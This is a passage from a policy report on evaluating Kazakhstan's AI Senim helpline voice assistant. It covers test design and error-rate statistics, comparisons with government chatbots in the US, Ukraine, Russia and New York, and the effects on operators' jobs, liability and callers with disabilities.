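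Using the same cards in both languages makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the assistant gets 37 of 456 cards wrong in Kazakh and 23 wrong in Russian, a gap of 3.1 points. If the two languages had used different questions, the margin of error on that gap would be 3.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But if 12 of the cards failed in both languages, the margin falls to 2.6 points, and the testers can be fairly confident that Kazakh speakers get worse answers.

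Serious errors are much harder to rule out. If an assistant makes no serious errors in 300 test calls, its true rate could still be about 1%, because an assistant with that rate would get through 300 calls without one about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 25,000 requests a month, a 1% rate would affect 250 callers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 calls with no serious errors. Passing calls on the riskiest subjects straight to operators is easier.

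Two people could make and grade the 912 calls in two languages in just under three weeks. This assumes that each call takes four minutes and that both people spend five minutes grading it, for a total of a little over 200 hours. Writing the answers would take additional time.

### Testing again and checking live calls

A test result is out of date as soon as the rules change. When an agency changes a fee, the experts should correct the answer key first, or graders will mark the new fee as a mistake. Testers then repeat every question about that service, along with a fixed set about other services, because a change to one part of a catalogue can affect searches elsewhere. This happened in Tlaxcala when the developer added a telephone directory. Testers need to repeat the whole test when the assistant gets a new language model or speech recogniser.

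Dates need particular care. If a fee rises on 1 January, a caller on 31 December may need the old fee or the new one, depending on when they plan to apply. The test should include both cases.

Staff should also listen to a random sample of live calls every week, because callers will ask questions that aren't on any card. If a new fault affects 2% of calls, a weekly sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including an affected call. After three weeks the chance is 95%, but by then the fault would have affected roughly 350 to 400 calls at AI Senim's reported volume. Sampling is therefore too slow to replace a test on the day a rule changes.

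A second sample can target suspicious calls, such as those in which the assistant repeated itself or the caller hung up during an answer. This helps staff find faults faster, but they can't use the sample to calculate the error rate, because these calls fail more often than ordinary ones.

### What Kazakhstan has tested

Kazakhstan has already tested one assistant, eGov AI, on a fairly large scale. National Information Technologies described the national AI platform at a webinar on 9 December 2025, according to the programme from ITU (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency. In the webinar slides, eGov AI's accuracy is 48.2% at first, 71.7% in a second wave of testing and 75.3% in a third. The third result is probably the 75% that Mun gave for the government's first AI agent.

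The slides then give a figure of 86% from manual tests by staff of the "НАО". This Russian abbreviation for a type of joint-stock company most likely refers here to Government for Citizens. If so, the corporation behind AI Senim already has staff who know how to run such a test, but they aren't independent, because the assistant they tested covers their own employer's services.

It is unclear how much of the rise from 75.3% to 86% was real improvement. The slides don't show how the three earlier waves were graded or whether the questions stayed the same. Staff may have graded more leniently, or developers may have trained the assistant on questions that later appeared in the test.

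For the Kazakh version, staff checked 2,475 questions and found 84% of the answers correct, so about 400 were wrong. The margin of error for a sample that size is only 1.4 points. The general version scored 86%, but no number of questions is reported. If it was 500, the two-point difference between the versions would have a margin of error of 3.4 points and could easily be due to chance. None of the figures separate harmless errors from serious ones.

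Tax Helper, an assistant that explains tax law, did much worse, with an accuracy of 60%. Its developers had received 1,196 responses from users. Tax law is a harder subject, and a new tax code was about to take effect. An average across all services would hide a result like this, so the corporation should publish AI Senim's accuracy by subject as well as by language.

Existing tests of Kazakh don't check whether a model answers questions about public services correctly. Qazinform's *AI trained in Kazakh language and culture to help preserve historical heritage* (2026) describes a new set of 500 questions about history and culture, but a model could get all of them right and still give the wrong fee for a passport.

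### The call to test eGov GPT

In The Astana Times on 30 November 2026, Elliott Ahn argued for a public test. Ahn starts from Kazakhstan's ambition to export its digital services. The country rose from 24th to 16th in the UN's 2026 survey of e-government, and it has agreed to transfer parts of eGov to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo. Ahn expects a government considering eGov GPT to ask how well it works in the languages people actually use.

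The piece also discusses the 84% and 86% for eGov AI. Ahn objects that these figures can't show whether eGov AI performs equally well in both languages, and that the staff checked only answers, whereas eGov GPT now prepares applications. The next test should therefore follow each request to its outcome.

Ahn proposes that native speakers write the same realistic scenarios in Kazakh and Russian for every service. Several testers would try each scenario, typed and spoken, in the app and at terminals in several offices. They would record whether the assistant guided the visitor correctly and whether it brought in a consultant when it should, using official procedures as the answer key. Mixed-language requests would form a separate group.

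This is a sound design for comparing languages, and most of it would work for AI Senim. But scenarios written for a test may be tidier than real questions, and using the same number for every service doesn't reflect what people ask about most. A helpline needs both matched scenarios, which can show whether Kazakh speakers get worse answers, and questions from real calls, which are better for estimating the overall error rate.

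No official reply to Ahn has turned up, which means little because the piece was only a few days old in early December. First Vice Minister Rostislav Konyashkin has said eGov GPT understands the mixed phrasing people use in daily life, but no test results for it have turned up.

### The American helpline

Outsiders have examined the telephone assistant of the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, more closely than any other found for this report. In *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), auditors from the agency's Office of the Inspector General recalculated the helpline's figures for the year to September 2025. Of about 94 million calls, automation handled 35 million (37%) and employees handled 33 million (35%). Callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million calls got a busy signal. The automated system includes a conversational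 bot that answers 74 common questions.

The auditors judged the agency's figures accurate, but their report also shows that the figures are of little use for judging the answers. Until April 2025, the agency counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location was counted twice. In the five months after the agency corrected this, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without giving a response or completing a task.

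The agency also reports that 87% of callers who answered its survey had their issue resolved on first contact, but callers who deal only with the automated system can't take that survey. The auditors didn't check whether the bot's answers were right.

Average waiting times can depend heavily on how an agency counts callbacks. For June 2025, the US Social Security Administration's "average speed of answer" was 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency recorded a wait of zero minutes for people who accepted the first offer of a callback. When Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff made test calls without asking for callbacks, they waited an hour and 45 minutes on average, and many of their calls dropped.

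The audit itself has drawn criticism. *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage*, by the advocacy group Social Security Works, cites a Washington Post report that the inspector general's office changed its report after the agency had reviewed it. Agencies routinely comment on draft audits, so the change doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

The best evidence on the answers themselves comes from a much smaller test. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the Social Security helpline about 25 times for its *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On some calls the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and on others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money. AARP calls the test unscientific, and 25 calls are far too few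 to give an error rate. Even if the bot had made no mistakes in 25 calls, its true error rate could have been as high as 11%.

These calls date from the bot's first months, and a lawyer at a legal aid group in Philadelphia told AARP that it had improved dramatically since its launch in April 2025. In October 2026, the agency reported in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) that call routing and voice recognition were handling 40% of calls. The figure happens to match AI Senim's, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Because it includes routing, some of those callers may have gone on to speak to an employee.

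### Ukraine and the Moscow region

Ukraine's State Employment Service has a voice assistant that is closer to AI Senim in size. The Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine reported in July 2026 that the assistant handled nearly 2,700 calls in its pilot. It answered every call outside business hours and about 20% of routine enquiries during the day, and the average response time fell to 18 seconds. The ministry did not report how many of the answers were correct.

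The plan is to expand AI Senim from about 4,000 calls a month to 80,000 after evaluating the pilot. If 5% of answers were wrong, misinformed callers would increase from 200 a month to 4,000. The pilot had enough calls to give a good estimate of the error rate before any expansion, provided that staff graded a random sample.

Diia.AI, the assistant on Ukraine's public-service portal, has answered by voice as well as text since July 2026. Users can like or dislike each answer, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request* (2026). These ratings will catch useless answers more reliably than wrong ones, because people often like an answer that sounds helpful even when it is wrong. Diia.AI also shows and saves the text of each spoken reply, so users can check it later. A telephone assistant could similarly send its answers by text message after the call.

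The same ministry is also moving its chat consultant to a telephone hotline. The consultant had processed more than 90% of chat requests, according to dev.ua's *The state gets a voice*. "Processed" may mean only that the software replied.

The region around Moscow has 19 voice robots, four of them added in 2026, according to CNews's *В экосистеме голосовых помощников Подмосковья пополнение* (2026). The regional ministry says it uses them for repeated questions and for collecting or passing on information in bulk. One of the new robots phones people who owe rent or fines for forest plots, and had made more than 1,400 calls by the time of 7 Дней's *В Подмосковье запустили четыре новых голосовых помощника* (2026). Making these calls is easier than answering a helpline, because the subject is set before the call begins. Neither article gives an error rate.

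In the *Index of AI assistants of public authorities*, Elizaveta Dyakova and Anna Sanina of HSE, a university in Moscow, compared Russian government chatbots from outside. They asked 25 experts to rank what matters in a chatbot and surveyed 134 citizens. Compliance with regulations makes up 34% of the score, technology 25%, functionality 24% and ease of use 17%. The index rated one chatbot, Robot Max, "high" and all the others "average". Answer quality is only part of functionality, so a chatbot could give many wrong answers and still score well.

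### How failures show themselves

A confident wrong answer is the hardest failure to notice. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023 to advise business owners, is a well-known government example. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found it telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

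Such a conversation looks like a success in the records. A warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help much, because people use an official service to avoid looking up the rule themselves.

Errors caused by outdated rules are easier to spot. They concern one service and begin on the day the rule changed, and every caller who asks about that point hears the same wrong fee or document. Complaints from service centres can reveal the pattern quickly if consultants have a simple way to report that the assistant led a visitor to bring the wrong papers.

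Software can detect loops by looking for a question or answer that occurs twice in a call. An AARP tester asked the American bot how to estimate a benefit, and it only recommended the agency's website. When the tester repeated the question, the reply mentioned estimates but was mostly about applying. KFF Health News describes a father who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son. The bot kept giving stock answers to other questions, and pressing a key had no effect. According to the Senate Finance Committee (2025), constituents also complained to Senator Ron Wyden's office that chatbots had answered a different question from the one they asked.

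Some callers give up, but the assistant can also end a call too early. Some clients of the Philadelphia legal aid group said the bot treated their question as answered and cut them off. Some test cards should therefore include a second question for the tester to ask only after the assistant has answered the first.

### Who is responsible for wrong advice

None of the sources found establishes who must compensate a caller for wrong advice from AI Senim. It could be Government for Citizens, or the agency whose rule the assistant misstated, or the company that built the software. The webinar slides list safety requirements in the AI law, including audits, stress tests, logging of all the model's operations and the option to suspend a system, but they don't cover who pays for a mistake.

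A caller who wants to complain first has to prove what the assistant said. The corporation could make this much easier by giving every call a reference number and sending the main points of the answer by text message. It could also promise that anyone who followed a recorded wrong answer may reapply without a second fee, as far as the law allows. A missed deadline is harder to fix because another agency may be responsible for the decision. Until the agencies agree on a procedure for these cases, the assistant should transfer questions about appeals and deadlines to an operator.

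## Staffing the contact centre

At its reported volume, AI Senim does the work of roughly three to six operators on a helpline that had more than 500 in 2023. That is too little to threaten many jobs. If the corporation gives the assistant a much larger share of the calls, operators will have longer and harder conversations, and some staff will have to maintain its answers and review its recordings.

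### The hours saved

Suppose AI Senim resolves 11,000 calls a month, and each would have taken an operator four minutes:

11,000 × 4 / 60 = 733 hours.

If an operator spends 120 hours a month talking to callers, this is the work of about six people.

We found no average call length for 1414. Staff at Azerbaijan's tax call centre averaged 3 minutes 39 seconds per call in 2025, according to its annual report, *Çağrı Mərkəzi 2025-ci il üzrə görülmüş işlər haqqında HESABAT*, so four minutes is a reasonable guess for 1414.

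The helpline's own totals for 2023 imply a smaller saving. If operators answered every call that the voice bot didn't take, 11,000 calls would occupy fewer than three operators, but the average call would last only 1 minute 44 seconds. Each operator would also have to talk to 200 people a day, whereas eGov.kz describes them as talking to "dozens". The short calls and the high daily count both suggest that many calls never reached an operator, but this is hard to reconcile with the same page's claim that 98.7% of callers got through and received advice.

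The saving also depends on what would have happened without the assistant. In May 2024 operators worked from 9 am to 9 pm, and the voice robot and a chatbot took over at night. A call that AI Senim resolves at midnight saves no operator's time unless the caller would otherwise have rung the next day. With four-minute calls and the repeat-call and night-call rates assumed earlier, the estimate changes as follows:

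| Resolved calls that save an operator's time | Hours a month | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,000 | 733 | 6.1 |
| All except the 15% whose callers ring again and reach an operator | 623 | 5.2 |
| Only the daytime calls, if half came at night | 367 | 3.1 |

Callers may gain less than the corporation does, because operators answer quickly. The average wait was 20 seconds in 2023, so 11,000 people who skip the queue save 61 hours in total. If the other 16,500 each spend a minute with the assistant before they reach an operator, they lose 275 hours, and callers as a whole lose more time than they save.

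The assistant is more useful at night and when the lines are overloaded. Azerbaijan's tax call centre received 11% more calls a month in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. Its staff answered roughly 39,700 a month, compared with 39,500 before, so nearly all the extra calls went unanswered. Lost calls rose from about 4,300 a month to 8,900, and the average wait from 52 seconds to 1 minute 29 seconds. Tax deadlines may make the first half of every year busier, but the pattern is typical of a line with no spare capacity. An assistant that handled a tenth of the calls in such a period could prevent a large share of the lost calls.

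### Longer calls

An assistant mostly removes short calls. Suppose three quarters of calls are simple and take three minutes, and the rest are complicated and take seven, for an average of four. If the assistant resolves 40% of all calls, and all of those are simple, the average for the remaining calls rises to 4 minutes 40 seconds. Complicated calls then take up about 63% of the time operators spend on calls, up from about 44%.

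In this example, calls fall by 40%, but hours of work fall by only 30%. A manager who cut the staff by 40% would leave the remaining staff with about 17% more work than they had time for. The real gap could be wider, because a call that the assistant has already failed to resolve may start with an annoyed caller and take longer than usual, as some of the handed-over chats on Taobao did.

The way operators are paid can make this worse. In July 2021 Government for Citizens began a pilot of piecework pay with bonuses for 106 operators, and eGov.kz still described pay as performance-based in 2024. It is unclear whether pay still depends on the number of calls. If it does, an operator in the example above, who would handle 14% fewer calls in the same hours, could earn less for harder work. The corporation should change the pay formula before it expands the assistant.

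New operators also lose the simple calls, such as questions about passports, that could prepare them for harder ones, such as disputes over disability payments. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan argues that employers who automate simple tasks need paid apprenticeships and a supervised route into the demanding ones. The 1414 centre could also send trainees some simple calls, even if AI Senim could answer them.

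AI can help operators as well as replace them. Punongbayan cites research published in 2025 in which customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and less experienced workers gained most. If the same held at 1414, the extra output would equal that of 75 operators, at least twelve times what AI Senim saves now. The gain might be smaller in Kazakh, and operators would still have to check the suggestions. Even so, a tool that finds the right rule for an operator during a call looks like a better investment than a modest expansion of AI Senim, and the operator can catch the tool's mistakes.

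### Keeping the answers right

The 1414 contact centre already has a procedure for keeping its operators informed. The *Rules for the operation of the Unified Contact Center* (Kazakhstan's Ministry for Investments and Development, 2016, amended in 2022 and 2023) require an agency that introduces a service to name a contact person, send the centre information about the service and arrange training for its staff. Both sides then sign a protocol, and operators start advising on the service five working days later.

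Changes to existing services are a bigger problem. The agency has five working days after a change to send the new information, so the centre's knowledge base can be out of date for a week. AI Senim takes about 6,300 requests in that time. If 2% of them concern the changed service, about 125 callers could hear the old rule. Agencies should send changes before they take effect, at least for services the assistant covers.

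Someone also has to listen to the assistant's calls. The centre records every incoming call, but eGov.kz mentions playing recordings back only after a complaint. Reviewing complaints can't replace the weekly random sample, because a caller who believed a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

A rough estimate puts this work at a little under one full-time operator:

- Reviewing 50 live calls a week, at nine minutes each to listen and grade, takes 33 hours a month.
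- Checking 100 services in two languages, for 15 minutes each, takes 50 hours.
- Making and grading 200 test calls after rule changes, also at nine minutes each, takes 30 hours.

These 113 hours would use up between a sixth and a third of the time saved. But the work depends mainly on the number of services, so it would hardly grow if AI Senim took ten times as many calls. Experienced operators are the obvious people to do it, because they know how callers phrase their questions and which rules confuse them.

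### Jobs

Searches found no statement by Government for Citizens about AI's effect on operators' jobs or about retraining operators because of AI. The rules require the centre to train and retrain its operators, but in knowledge of public services, not for a move to other work.

The closest official comments are about other employees and do not commit Government for Citizens to anything. At a government press conference in October 2026, Vice-Minister Bakhtiyar Mukhametkaliyev said that AI would let civil servants spend less time on routine work, Время reported. A month earlier, Bagdat Mussin, who runs the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, had to explain remarks about possible job cuts. He said the aim was to streamline routine tasks, not to carry out mass layoffs, according to Ак Жайык's *Глава «Казахтелеком» объяснил слова о возможных сокращениях из-за ИИ* (2026).

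So far 1414 has hired more people while automating. It had 353 operators in late 2021, when the voice robot had just resumed work, and more than 500 in 2023. Requests grew at about the same rate, from 20 million in 2021 to 29.3 million in 2023. The robot may have reduced hiring, but demand grew so fast that the effect doesn't show in the staffing totals. Calls fell to 27.1 million in 2024, so the next round of automation could have a more visible effect.

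Call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such falls since the firm's data began in 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

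In the Philippines, the industry association reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Both reports can be right, because the Philippine total includes work other than answering calls, and some of the growth may be jobs that moved there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI reduces language barriers. Punongbayan adds that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation.

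1414 can't count on that kind of growth, because a state helpline has no foreign clients to win. If its operators lose their jobs, they may struggle to find better ones. Among call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%.

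The location of the jobs matters too, because some of the centre's host cities probably have few similar employers. In 2024 it had offices in Astana, Shymkent, Kostanay, Kokshetau, Petropavlovsk, Kyzylorda and Taraz, and 26 of its employees had disabilities. AI Senim currently saves only a few people's work, so the corporation could adjust by not replacing some of the employees who leave.

### The digital offices

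The service centres are changing more than the helpline. In the digital offices opened since June 2026, visitors serve themselves at terminals with eGov GPT instead of joining a general queue for a counter. According to *В Казахстане открываются AI ЦОНы* (Брынюк, 2026), nine were open by mid-November, in Astana, Shymkent, Turkestan, Zhezkazgan, Satpayev, Uralsk, Petropavlovsk, Karaganda and Taraz.

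Besides the terminals and consultants, each office has a tenth of its floor space set aside for teaching people to use digital services. The ministry also plans lockers where people can collect finished documents at any hour. Forbes.kz's *Государственные услуги по-новому* (2026) reports that the Almaty office, which opened later in November with support from Halyk Bank and a charitable foundation, has a terminal where people can apply for a passport or identity card in a few minutes.

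These offices could offer other work to operators from the 1414 helpline. Five of the seven cities where the helpline had staff in 2024 now have a digital office, and the consultants there need much the same knowledge as operators. Consultants also need to be able to teach visitors how to apply for themselves, which often takes longer than doing the application for them.

Officials say requests to service centre operators have fallen by 30%, but neither the digital offices nor AI Senim can explain much of the drop. According to Брынюк, the ministry said it happened over "recent years", as people got used to obtaining services online. The earlier government account dated the whole drop to between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. By either account, most or all of it came before the first digital office opened, and months before the corporation presented AI Senim.

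Calls to 1414 rose by almost half between 2021 and 2023, while more services were moving online, so fewer visits to a counter don't necessarily mean fewer calls. Operators often help people register on the portal, get an electronic signature remotely or submit an electronic appeal, none of which people had to do when they applied on paper.

### Callers who need a person

A voice assistant makes some things easier for people with disabilities. Uzbekistan's public-service portal has an assistant that understands spoken Uzbek and reads text aloud. Its developer, UZINFOCOM, presents it as useful for people who can't read or type in *Muxlisa AI is now on the my.gov.uz portal* (2025). A blind caller is better off getting a clear answer from AI Senim at midnight than waiting until morning.

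Other callers are worse off if they have to go through the assistant to reach an operator. Someone who speaks slowly after a stroke may pause long enough for the software to interrupt. An older caller may not hear a synthetic voice well or remember a list of documents. The software makes more recognition errors with Kazakh speakers than with Russian speakers, so Kazakh speakers may need an operator more often.

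Many of these people can't simply use the app instead. eGov Mobile has 11.7 million users, of whom 6.4 million are active in a given month, according to gov.kz's *2025 results* (2025). Across all channels, people received more than 292.5 million public services in 2025, 94% of them electronically, according to gov.kz's *Итоги работы за 2025 год*. The other 6% was about 17.5 million services.

Some callers also get help at home through an operator. 1414 accepts applications for home care for people with disabilities, and a failed call could delay that care. For a fee, Government for Citizens also offers a personal manager who visits people at home and helps them obtain a service. People who can't use the assistant shouldn't have to pay for help that an operator would have given for free.

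The best safeguard is an immediate handover to an operator for anyone who asks. People who always need an operator could ask the corporation to remember their phone number and connect them directly. The assistant could use 1414's existing callback system for people who ring at night. Deaf people need to be able to reach an operator in writing, which the helpline's chatbot already allows.

The waiting-time rule needs an update as well. It sets an average of 30 seconds from the start of the call to a "response", and a machine that picks up immediately might satisfy it even if the caller then spends ten minutes trying to reach a person. The corporation should also measure the time from a caller's first request for a person to an operator's answer. The rules let callers rate the service after they speak to an operator, so people who never reach one may have no say. Extending the survey to them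 would help, though it would still miss those who hang up in frustration.

The helpline needs more operators than it uses on an ordinary day because some calls come in sudden waves. In 2024 it advised people on compensation for property damaged or destroyed by floods, and it has also served as a hotline for relatives looking for missing people. The assistant can keep lines free by handling routine questions, such as those about passports, but it can do little else to help with these calls.
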